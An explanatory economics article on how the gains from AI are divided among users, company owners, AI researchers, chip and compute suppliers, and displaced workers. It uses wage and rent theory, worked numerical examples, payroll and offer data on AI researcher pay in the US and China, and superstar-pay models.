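# Who captures the gains from AI: researchers, companies, users and other workers

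## Who can gain from a new technology: wages, profits, rents and lower prices

A new technology produces an economic gain when people get more value out of the same labour, machines and materials than they did before. Even a large gain can go almost entirely to a small group. Artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the question of how its gains will be divided. In the summer of 2025 Meta, Facebook's owner, was offering AI researchers pay packages that could top $100 million in the first year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). A year later Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, looked at payroll records for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning occupations with many tasks that AI could do or speed up. Employment in that group was about 19% lower than it would have been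 if it had grown as fast as employment of people the same age in jobs that AI affects less. They found no widespread job loss across the economy, and they do not claim to know how much of the gap AI caused.

Some money may have moved from junior workers to star researchers. But a company that replaces a junior employee with software also pays for chips and electricity, may keep a profit, and may cut its prices.

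### The parties and how each gets paid

Five groups can receive part of the gain from AI, each through a different channel.

| Party | Channel | What makes its part larger |
|---|---|---|
| Users, both people and firms | Lower prices, better or free services | Competition among AI companies |
| Owners of AI companies | Profits, and a higher value for their shares | A product that rivals cannot copy |
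| Staff of AI companies, including researchers | Salary, bonus and shares | Rival employers bidding for the same people |
| Suppliers of chips, cloud computing and power | Sales at prices above their own costs | Scarcity of what they sell |
| Other workers | Higher or lower wages, more or fewer jobs | Work that AI makes more valuable |

Users' gains are the easiest to overlook because they don't arrive as income. The overview *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists more accurate search, faster customer service and better diagnostics among the ways people benefit, and notes that standard economic statistics miss part of that value. Economists call the user's gain consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. When the user is a firm, the gain first appears as profit, and it reaches the public only if competition pushes the firm to cut its prices.

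Owners gain when they can do something more cheaply than their rivals. *Technology and incentives*, from the free economics textbook CORE Econ, gives the example of an inventor who finds a cheaper way to reproduce sound. As long as competitors cannot copy the method, the inventor can charge their price, or slightly less, and keep the difference between that price and the lower cost. Once they can copy it, the price falls towards cost and the gain passes to customers.

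Inventors do not always profit much from their inventions. Richard Arkwright became very rich from spinning machinery in the British cotton industry of the late eighteenth century, while Samuel Crompton, whose spinning mule cut the labour needed to make yarn, died poor (Acemoglu and Johnson, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, 2024).

### What sets a wage

The simplest account of pay assumes a competitive labour market, where firms can hire all the workers they want at the going wage. No single firm sets this wage, which economists call the competitive wage. The marginal product of labour is the extra output that one more worker adds. eCampusOntario's *Theory of Labour Markets* defines the value of the marginal product as this extra output multiplied by its price. That value falls as a firm takes on more people, so the firm keeps hiring until the value of the last worker's extra output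 just covers the wage.

In this account, wages depend on how much one more worker adds to output, not on average output per worker, which is what people usually mean by productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that the two measures normally move together but need not.

Suppose ten agents on a support desk handle 1,000 calls a day, and each call is worth $2 to the firm. The average agent brings in $200 a day. The tenth agent adds 90 calls, worth $180, and the going wage is $150 a day, so the firm gains by employing all ten. Now the firm installs an AI system that answers routine calls, and the desk handles 1,200 calls a day. Output per agent rises by 20%, to $240. But the software would have handled most of the tenth agent's calls anyway, so that agent now adds only 40 calls, worth $80. That is less than the $150 wage, so the firm does better without the tenth agent. If many firms cut jobs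 for the same reason, more agents compete for fewer jobs and the going wage falls.

Economists often describe output with the Cobb-Douglas formula, Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology and a is a number between 0 and 1. The marginal product of labour is then (1−a) × Y/L, a fixed fraction of output per worker. If workers are paid their marginal product, 1−a is 0.6 and output per worker is $100, the wage is $60. A better technology that raises A, and with it output per worker to $120, raises the wage to $72. Automation also lowers 1−a, because machines take over tasks. If output per worker rises to $120 while 1−a falls to 0.45, the wage falls to $54, a 10% drop despite a 20% rise in output per worker.

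The fraction 1−a is also the labour share, the part of income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital and firms. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes two effects of automation. It displaces workers from some tasks, which reduces demand for them, and it raises productivity, which increases demand for labour in other tasks. Wages can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger, but in this framework automation always lowers labour's share of output. New tasks in which people have the advantage push labour's share up, and Acemoglu and Johnson regard them as the more powerful way for workers to gain.

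Whether a technology raises or lowers someone's pay depends on its relation to their work. AI is a substitute for workers when it does their tasks instead of them, and a complement when it makes their remaining work more valuable. The model in Jackson and Kanik's *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) sorts workers along these lines. British handloom weavers encountered both kinds of technology within a generation. Spinning machines cut the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from some 2,000 hours around 1780 to 300 by about 1795. The cheaper yarn needed weaving, so these machines complemented the weavers, who did well. The power loom, which came later, was a substitute. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), handloom weavers earned roughly twice as much as factory workers in 1806 and 25% less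 by 1820. Meanwhile, the cotton industry grew from 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to at least 7% by 1813.

Competition is only the benchmark, because bargaining power also affects who gains. Most of the weavers could not vote and none had a legal right to bargain collectively, which Acemoglu and Johnson count as a separate reason why they got so little. In a modern setting, CORE Econ's *The supply side of the macroeconomy* shows how output per worker splits into wages and profits, and how firms with more power over their customers or employees push the real wage down. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, illustrates the gap between productivity and pay with a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more issues an hour with AI help. Their employer could have used that gain to raise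 wages, take on more business or reduce staff, and we cannot tell which from the productivity figure alone.

### Rent, and why high pay proves little

In economics, a rent is income above what is needed to keep a person, machine or firm in its present use. In an example from CORE Econ, a concert is worth $55 to you and the ticket costs $25, so going gives you a net benefit of $30. Your next best option, babysitting for the neighbours, would give you a net benefit of $22, so your rent from going to the concert is $8. Workers earn rents in the same way. CORE Econ's *The firm and its employees* defines an employment rent as the amount by which a job is worth more to its holder than the next best alternative, which in that model is being unemployed and looking for work.

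Measured this way, how much of a very high salary is rent depends on the alternative. Suppose a researcher earns $5 million a year at one AI company and could earn $4.8 million at a rival or $200,000 at a university. The rent from working for this particular employer is $200,000, which is relevant to how much the employer could cut pay before losing the researcher. The rent from working in the AI industry at all is $4.8 million, a figure relevant to how much the AI boom has done for that person.

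Neither figure gives the researcher's share of the gain, because that depends on what the work was worth. If the researcher was paid $5 million for ideas that saved the company $50 million in computing costs, the other $45 million went to someone else, perhaps shareholders or users. If the ideas saved nothing, the owners bore the $5 million cost. An offer also isn't pay until it is accepted. Meta disputed as inaccurate a report that it had offered one researcher as much as $1.5 billion, and he had not accepted, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025).

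### Dividing the gain from one task

Suppose a customer values a task at $100 and a worker has been doing it for $70. An AI service now does it for $40. Of that price, $25 pays for compute (the chips and running time), $8 pays the AI company's staff, who could earn $5 for the same effort elsewhere, and $7 is profit. The worker moves to another job that pays $50.

The customer used to come out $30 ahead and now comes out $60 ahead, a gain of $30. The owner gains $7 and the staff gain $3, the difference between $8 and $5. The worker loses $20, so the net gain is $20.

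Counting the resources used gives the same total. Doing the task with AI uses $30 of resources ($25 of compute and $5 of staff time) and frees a worker whose time is worth $50 in the new job, so the economy is $20 better off. This treats the $25 as the true cost of compute and the $7 as pure rent, which is a simplification because some profit only compensates investors for what they could have earned elsewhere.

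Each row below the first changes one fact and leaves the rest alone.

| Case | Customer | Owner | Staff | Compute supplier | Worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | +$30 | +$7 | +$3 | $0 | −$20 | +$20 |
| AI service costs $60, not $40 | +$10 | +$27 | +$3 | $0 | −$20 | +$20 |
| Staff bargain their pay up to $13 | +$30 | +$2 | +$8 | $0 | −$20 | +$20 |
| The $25 of compute costs its supplier only $15 | +$30 | +$7 | +$3 | +$10 | −$20 | +$30 |
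| Worker's next job pays $70 | +$30 | +$7 | +$3 | $0 | $0 | +$40 |
| Worker's next job pays $25 | +$30 | +$7 | +$3 | $0 | −$45 | −$5 |

As long as the customer still buys, a higher price or a tougher negotiation changes how the gain is divided but not its total. At a price of $75, the customer would go back to the worker, and there would be no gain to divide. The fourth row shows that part of the gain can go to the AI company's suppliers, so an account that stops at the AI company can miss it.

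In the last row, unlike the others, the economy as a whole is worse off, even though the customer still saves money and the AI company still makes a profit. This happens because $45 of the worker's $70 was rent. The customer switches to save $30, but the switch uses $30 of resources to free labour that is worth only $25 elsewhere. The economy would break even if the worker's next job paid $30.

In the starting case, the winners together gain $40, so they could pay the worker $20 and still be ahead, but nothing in the market requires them to.

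### Three comparisons that get confused

Arguments about who gains from AI often slide between three different comparisons. The starting case above yields a different picture for each.

Comparing researchers with other workers means looking at inequality in pay among workers. Pay for the AI company's staff rises from $5 to $8, while the displaced worker's pay falls from $70 to $50. Data on pay by occupation are relevant to this comparison, but profits are not.

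A comparison of labour with capital counts both the researcher and the displaced worker as labour. In the example, the staff and the worker together earned $75 before and earn $58 now, so labour lost $17 while the owner gained $7. In the US economy, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labour share of nonfarm business output at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose 2.1% and hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0%. These figures are preliminary, and they reflect everything that happened in American business, so they cannot be read as the effect of AI. The labour share also does not show how pay is divided among workers. A large bonus for a researcher raises it just as a raise for a thousand cleaners would, so it could hold steady while pay became far more unequal.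 Researchers who hold company stock also gain as owners when its price rises, so some of their gains go to them as capital rather than labour.

Producers are everyone who earns money from making the service, and users are those who buy it. The producers (the owner, the staff and the displaced worker) are together $10 worse off, and the customer is $30 better off. The labour share leaves out the customer's gain because it measures only how the money customers pay is divided. The customer now pays $40 for the task instead of $70, and it is still worth $100 to them.

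The groups overlap. The worker who lost $20 on this task may save money as a customer on the next one, and may own a few shares in the AI company through a pension.

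## What AI researchers are paid

The most reliable figures on AI researchers' pay come from American payroll records and stop in 2021. Later figures come from company accounts, job advertisements, recruiters' estimates and press reports of offers. These sources measure different things, and some of the largest figures are for money that nobody has received.

### Payroll records up to 2021

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. They linked Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly papers that lists each author's name and institution, to a US Census Bureau dataset of quarterly earnings. The earnings dataset draws on the states' unemployment insurance records and covers over 95% of private-sector employment.

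Matching papers to payroll records was difficult because a paper does not give its author's date of birth or home address. For each author, the team searched for people with the same name living within 50 miles of the author's institution, and often found several. They then kept the candidate whose payroll records showed work for that institution within two years of the paper's publication.

The team counted someone as an AI researcher if they had published more papers in one of these fields than in any other: AI, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimisation or data science. This group is broader than the research staff of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, but it leaves out anyone who has never published. "Industry" here means every employer other than universities, colleges and business or computer-training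 schools.

| Yearly earnings, in 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 | +226% |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | +119% |
| Academia, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 | +30% |
| Academia, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 | +1% |

Being in the top 1% of AI researchers in industry took earnings of at least $1.94 million in 2021. The gap between this threshold and the one for academic AI researchers grew fivefold, from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by 75%.

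Average pay for AI researchers in academia rose from $73,000 to $87,000 but fell 22% after inflation. As the field grew, PhD students and part-time teachers, who earn less, made up more of the group, so individual professors did not necessarily lose that much. Across all scientific fields, average academic pay fell by only 0.8% after inflation.

Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who moved from a university to industry between 2004 and 2018 with others of the same age and field who also changed jobs but stayed in academia. Three years after the move, those who went to industry earned 63% more than they would have if their pay had grown in line with the other group's. For scientists in all fields, the gain was 23%. A typical professor could not count on a 63% raise, because people with good offers are more likely to leave and the estimate covers only those who stayed in industry.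 Most leavers were also young. In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 left for industry, compared with 1.1% of older ones.

AI researchers increasingly went to big, established companies. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. After that, the share of researchers under 40 leaving each year for firms with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share leaving for other employers stayed at 2.6%. Three years after moving, researchers published about 65% fewer papers a year and obtained more than six times as many patents, though they had started from only 0.06 patents a year each. This affects who gains from their work, because rivals can freely copy a published idea but not a patented one.

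The payroll figures end a year before the launch of ChatGPT. The team matched only 63% of author records, partly because some authors live far from the institution they list. Earnings include shares when staff receive them and options when staff exercise them, but not unexercised options or later gains on shares that staff keep. Top pay in industry was therefore probably higher than the table shows. The records also omit consulting fees, so they understate the income of professors who advise companies.

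### Offers, grants and cash

Most figures for later years are for offers, grants or cash. An offer is only what an employer proposes. A grant is a promise of shares, which companies usually hand over in instalments over several years and record at an estimated value. Cash is salary, bonus and the proceeds of any shares the person has sold.

Suppose a researcher accepts a package of $4 million over four years, made up of $400,000 a year in salary and bonus and $2.4 million in shares at today's price. A headline could describe this as $4 million or as $1 million a year. In the first year the researcher receives $400,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. If the company is private, the shares are hard to sell until it lists on a stock exchange or organises a sale for its staff, known as a tender offer. If the share price halves before then, the first year's pay will be worth $700,000. A researcher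 who leaves after a year does not receive the other $3 million.

宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, similarly distinguishes wages, options and net worth. Wages arrive every month, the next round of investors sets the price of the options, and net worth depends on an outside buyer paying real money.

### The pay ladder in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that postdoctoral researchers in the United States earn around $50,000 a year, ordinary researchers at frontier labs about $1 million and the few at the top over $30 million. The evidence is weaker for the higher figures. The postdoc figure comes from a National Science Foundation report and is close to what postdocs actually receive. The $1 million figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from employees, and these usually include shares at their estimated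 value. The $30 million figure comes from news reports, which mostly describe offers or packages spread over several years.

Advertised pay and company accounts fit the middle of this ladder. According to Fortune (2026), salaries at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, start above $200,000 for many roles, with shares on top. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, and Ingham (2026) calculated from its accounts that their average salary was about £794,000. The accounts also record £168 million of share-based pay, or about £1.5 million a person, which brings the average cost per employee to about £2.3 million. The share figure is an accounting value, so staff may receive more or less than that from their shares.

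The average pay package at OpenAI's London office was more than £2.3 million in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. That was roughly double the previous year's £1.1 million and 58 times the median pay of full-time workers in Britain. The average covers sales and policy staff as well as researchers. The article reports that pay within the office varies enormously and that AI researchers get the most.

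OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, at their value when granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reported that Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month in late 2026, equivalent to over $1.2 million a year. Both averages cover all staff, not only researchers.

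Claims about individuals are much harder to check. In November 2026 the investor Jason Calacanis said on the podcast *All-In* that a new computer science graduate had received an offer of $40 million in stock over four years. The headline of 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) attributed the offer to Anthropic. If the offer was real, it was worth $10 million a year at the share price at the time, about ten times Epoch AI's figure for an experienced researcher. But this is one investor's account of one offer, so it is not evidence of what graduates earn.

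### Meta's offers

The best-known figure for AI researchers' pay in 2025 was $100 million, which Meta was said to be offering individual researchers to join its new superintelligence lab. Many reports called it a signing bonus, meaning cash paid at the start. 宁明亮Seerning collected the reactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that Meta was making offers to researchers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also said the offers were real, and called them cheap next to the value companies were creating. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

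These statements can all be true. Altman and Mann were in a good position to know about the offers, though they were also Meta's rivals, and they confirmed only that Meta made offers, not that anyone had received $100 million. Stone disputed how the money was described but didn't rule out that some packages reached that total. A $100 million package paid over four years, mostly in shares, comes to $25 million a year, which is very different from $100 million in cash on arrival.

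Meta also reportedly offered $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). The $1.5 billion offer described earlier was larger, but Meta disputed that report.

Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to People in AI figures cited by 宁明亮Seerning. The same source put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years, so many of them had yet to receive most of a four-year grant.

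### Pay in China

Chinese companies rarely publish what they pay, so most figures come from recruiters and staff. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes the 2026 market as a pyramid. The dollar amounts below are converted at 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

| Group | Yearly package | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Leading figures in model teams | 100 million yuan or more ($14 million) | A few per company |
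| Well-known senior researchers | Over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) | 10 to 20 per large company |
| Top new graduates | 5 million yuan or more ($700,000) | Dozens per company |
| Ordinary researchers | 2–3 million yuan ($280,000–$420,000) | The largest group |

These packages mix cash with shares. A doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance, TikTok's owner, on 6 million yuan said the sum included ByteDance options, separate shares tied to its AI assistant Doubao, and a bonus. Doctoral interns in core teams earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, up from an average of 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier.

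Recruiters quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) say that core specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Kimi's developer Moonshot AI routinely command 10 million yuan a year in cash and equity. They also say that an employer now has to offer at least 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, to attract a senior DeepSeek researcher. That figure is what another employer would have to offer, so it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek itself pays.

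The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If only 10 to 20 people at each large company earn above 10 million yuan, that sum can't be routine for core specialists unless "core" means very few people. Recruiters mostly see people who are changing jobs, and those moves bring the biggest raises. One researcher's pay rose from 1 million to 3 million yuan when he moved to a large company, according to colleagues who spoke to 智能涌现. The lower figures are probably a better guide to what most Chinese researchers earn.

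### How few people are at the top

Around 2020, Akcigit and colleagues could trace about 22,500 publishing AI researchers in American industry. About 1 per cent of them, or roughly 200 people, earned $1.94 million or more. The true number was somewhat higher, because the team could not match every author. A recruiter told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model.

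The wider pool of accomplished researchers is much larger. The 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most prestigious, accepted papers by 25,677 authors. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* examined more than 10,000 of them:

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| First degree from a Chinese university | 46% | 57% |

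Only 13% of 2025 NeurIPS authors had a first degree from the United States. The American research workforce still relies heavily on people who trained elsewhere. For every researcher with an American first degree who worked in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree worked in the United States. Google was the leading institution in 2022, and Peking University was in 2025. A NeurIPS paper is a sign of research ability, but many NeurIPS authors work at universities on academic pay.

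Companies recruit most heavily among highly cited researchers early in their careers. In a model cited by Sanders and Schneier, based on nearly seven million papers, those about five years in were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations. Women made up 23% of AI researchers in American industry around 2020 but only 12% of the top tenth of earners, according to Akcigit and colleagues.

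Because a few packages are so large, average pay can be well above what most staff earn. If a lab paid 99 researchers $1 million a year and one researcher the $62.5 million a year that Meta reportedly offered, the average would be about $1.6 million. Outside the frontier labs, ordinary pay was far lower. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research in American industry earned an average of $158,000 a year and women $113,000, in 2015 dollars. These are geometric means, which are less affected by very high earners than ordinary averages are. The $1.94 million threshold for the top 1% in 2021 was about 12 times the men's figure and 17 times the women's.

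## Why a few researchers are paid so much more than the rest

A star researcher at a frontier AI lab is reportedly paid $30 million, 600 times as much as a postdoctoral researcher on $50,000. The star may not be vastly better at the job, because in some markets a small difference in ability produces a large difference in pay. Sherwin Rosen explained how this happens in a 1981 article, *The Economics of Superstars*.

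### Rosen's two premises

The first premise is that one person's work can reach a large market at little extra cost. A plumber, by contrast, can fix only one sink at a time. If plumber A's repair is worth $110 to a customer and plumber B's is worth $100, A can charge only about 10% more.

Now suppose two singers, A and B, have the same ten million listeners, who each buy one album. A's album is worth $11 to each listener, B's is worth $10, and copies cost nothing to make. B would rather cut the price than sell nothing, but even if B's album is free, listeners will still pay up to $1 for A's. A earns just under $10 million and B earns nothing, although the gap in quality is the same 10% as between the plumbers. Real listeners differ in taste, so B would keep some fans and the split would be less extreme.

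Pay data fit this premise. In US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures compiled by Epoch AI, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4. Reach may not explain the whole difference, because these occupations also differ in other ways, such as how steady the work is.

The second premise is that several lesser people can't replace one better person. If an employer could get the same output from two people half as good, it would never pay the better person more than those two cost. A sprint is the extreme case, because two slower runners can't replace one fast one. Few people remember who came second to Usain Bolt in the 100 metres at the London Olympics, though the gap was only 0.12 seconds.

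Perri (2012) argues in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* that superstar effects can arise in markets without Rosen's conditions, and that small gaps in quality may not lead to large gaps in earnings. Very unequal pay in an occupation is therefore weak evidence that Rosen's mechanism is at work there. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) describes a more basic disagreement about whether success reflects talent. Rosen thought stars were more talented than their rivals, though by much less than their earnings suggest. Adler argued in 1985 that stars can emerge even among equally talented artists, because people enjoy an artist more when others know that artist too. Something similar could happen in AI if a famous name helps a lab attract investors and other researchers.

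### Matching the best people to the largest firms

AI researchers rarely sell directly to the public. They work for employers with large budgets, so a later version of Rosen's idea fits them better. Gabaix and Landier (2008) developed it in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* to explain chief executives' pay.

In their model, each firm hires one chief executive, and a more talented one raises the firm's value by a larger percentage. If the better of two executives would add an extra 0.1%, that is worth $100 million to a firm valued at $100 billion and $10 million to a firm valued at $10 billion, so the larger firm can outbid the smaller one. The best executive ends up at the largest firm, the second best at the second largest, and so on. At each step up this ranking, pay rises by the extra value the slightly better executive adds at that firm. The top executive's pay is the sum of all these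 increases, which get bigger as the firms do.

With exponents that Gabaix and Landier estimated from American data, the main formula is:

pay = constant × (size of a typical large firm)^(2/3) × (size of the executive's own firm)^(1/3)

An executive's pay therefore depends on the size of both the employer and the other bidders. An executive at a firm eight times as large as another earns twice as much, because the cube root of 8 is 2. But if every firm becomes eight times as large, pay rises eightfold, because rivals can also offer eight times as much.

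The differences in talent behind these pay gaps can be tiny. Typical pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million in 2004. Gabaix and Landier calculated that having the best chief executive in the country for a year would have raised the value of the 250th largest American company, worth about $25 billion in 2003, by 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet their model puts the best executive's pay at more than six times that of the executive ranked 250th.

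Gabaix and Landier inferred the 0.016% from pay and firm size, assuming that the model was right. They also offer a rougher check that needs fewer assumptions. If a $25 billion company declines to hire a better executive who costs $25 million more, its board must expect a gain of less than 0.1% of its value. "Talent" here means what a board can judge from past results, and true ability probably varies more.

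The model's record is mixed. As it predicts, the pay of American chief executives and the market value of large companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. It doesn't fit the period before 1970, or Japan in the 1980s, where executive pay did not keep up with soaring company values. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, tested the model on new data from the financial crisis. Average firm value fell 17% between 2007 and 2009 and pay fell 28%. In the next two years firm value rose 19% and pay rose 22%.

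### A lab with a $10 billion compute budget

The same reasoning works for an AI lab if its compute budget takes the place of firm size. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, and researcher A would make that compute 3% more productive while researcher B would make it 2% more productive. A's work is worth as much to the lab as $300 million of extra compute, and B's as much as $200 million. The gap is $100 million a year, even though the lab is only about 1% more productive with A than with B. If the budget halves, the gap halves to $50 million, with no change in either person's ability.

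The lab would pay up to $100 million extra to have A instead of B, but it will probably pay much less, because A's pay depends on what the next-highest bidder would offer. Suppose the only other bidder is a rival lab with a $4 billion budget. Each lab has one post to fill, and plenty of people as good as B would take it for $5 million a year. For the rival, having A instead of B is worth 1% of $4 billion, or $40 million, so it will offer up to $45 million. The first lab has to offer slightly more than that. It pays about $40 million more than it would for B, gets $100 million more in value and keeps the difference of about $60 million.

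| Case | Employer's budget | Rival's budget | A's pay | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10bn | $4bn | $45m | $60m |
| Both budgets halve | $5bn | $2bn | $25m | $30m |
| Only the employer's budget halves | $5bn | $4bn | $45m | $10m |
| Rival's budget grows to match | $10bn | $10bn | $105m | $0 |
| Three people are as good as A | $10bn | $4bn | $5m | $100m |

When the rival can spend as much as the employer, A receives the full value of A's advantage. If three people are equally good and would all work for $5 million, they compete for two posts and the premium disappears. Top pay therefore requires talent, well-funded competitors and a shortage of equally good researchers. Epoch AI makes the same point about scarcity with a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which each extra researcher of the same quality adds much less than the one before because they all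 search the same pool of ideas.

### Do the premises hold for AI research?

Anson Ho notes in an essay for Epoch AI that ChatGPT has almost a billion users and that a handful of models serve them, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them at once.

Reach may matter even more in AI than the $10 billion example suggests. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more at a larger scale. To illustrate with invented numbers, a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each input, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 arithmetic operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If so, A might add 3% at the large lab but only 1% at a small one. Pay at the top would then rise faster than budgets, and fall faster when budgets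 shrink.

The second premise, that a lab can't easily replace a star with several very good researchers, is harder to settle. Epoch AI argues for it by pointing to the shortage of compute. Suppose a lab can run only ten large experiments at a time, and a star learns something useful from three of them while a very good researcher learns from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they learn from the same two. The star's advantage is research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret the results.

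The example assumes its conclusion, though. If different researchers learned from different experiments, two very good ones might together do better than the star. Epoch AI itself notes that researchers differ somewhat and can coordinate.

Models of AI research give a rough idea of how far hiring more researchers can make up for hiring less able ones. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is research work and compute is what the lab uses for experiments. With compute fixed, doubling the labour gives about 1.46 times the progress, and doubling the progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. Even these figures overstate what large teams achieve, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically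 accelerating AI research right now*).

Still, by this formula, adding researchers also helps, which limits what taste is worth. Suppose A's judgement lets a lab learn 1% more from all its experiments, which is like having 1% more compute. The formula implies that about 0.8% more labour would produce the same progress. A lab with 1,000 researchers and $10 billion of research compute could therefore match the gain from A's judgement with either $100 million of extra compute or about eight extra researchers, who would cost about $8 million at $1 million each.

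So A's advantage is worth close to $100 million only if the lab can't find eight more good people, or if those people would add less than the formula implies. Both are plausible when experiments are scarce and teams are hard to coordinate, but this is the weakest point in applying Rosen's argument to AI.

A direct measure of researchers' quality would help settle whether it explains the pay gap, but Epoch AI knows of no good one. The evaluation organisation METR has a set of research tasks called RE-Bench, but these are small and self-contained, such as further training GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Work at a frontier lab involves millions of lines of code, vague goals and many colleagues. Without an independent measure, people may be tempted to judge researchers' quality by their pay, which makes it circular to explain the pay by quality.

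### Algorithms and compute

How much a lab will pay for good ideas also depends on how much of its progress comes from ideas rather than from more chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, attributes most of the recent progress to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

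In Kaplan's data, some models also improved without getting better at predicting text, the skill they learn in the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at prediction, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The later gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than its o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149. The two companies use different text to measure prediction, so comparisons between their models are less reliable.

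Researchers still depend on chips. Reinforcement learning uses compute, and so do the experiments that lead to new algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, says in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that much of the recent gain came from algorithms, but that compute remains an important foundation. A's 3% improvement is worth $300 million only because it applies to $10 billion of compute.

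Kaplan's evidence also concerns research as a whole, while superstar pay depends on the difference between the best researcher and the next best. Suppose an algorithm saves a lab $1 billion a year, and the next-best candidate would have found it one month later. Hiring the faster researcher was worth one month's savings, about $83 million.

### Other explanations for the gap

High pay has other possible explanations besides the superstar effect, and several of them may be true at once. Epoch AI mentions most of them but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

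Top researchers may be ten times as productive as their colleagues. This is plausible if research takes several skills whose effects multiply, such as inventing algorithms, writing reliable code and running thousands of chips together. Someone 60% better than a colleague at each of five such skills would be about ten times as productive, since 1.6^5 is about 10.5. But nobody has measured these skills or shown that their effects multiply.

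Some of the pay may be for what researchers know about their last employer's methods. A researcher who knows that a $200 million experiment failed can save a new employer $200 million without having any unusual talent. Labs act as if such knowledge is valuable. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, 2026). The major labs also usually keep the compute behind each model secret. This secrecy doesn't show how much of anyone's pay is for knowing the secrets, though.

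Many top researchers also lead teams. Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's best-known researchers, recently described himself as a manager there. Gabaix and Landier extend their model to lower-ranking executives by treating each one as the head of a smaller firm. In the model, an executive whose decisions affect one-eighth as much value as the chief executive's earns half as much. By the same reasoning, a team leader's pay would depend on both personal ability and how much compute the team controls.

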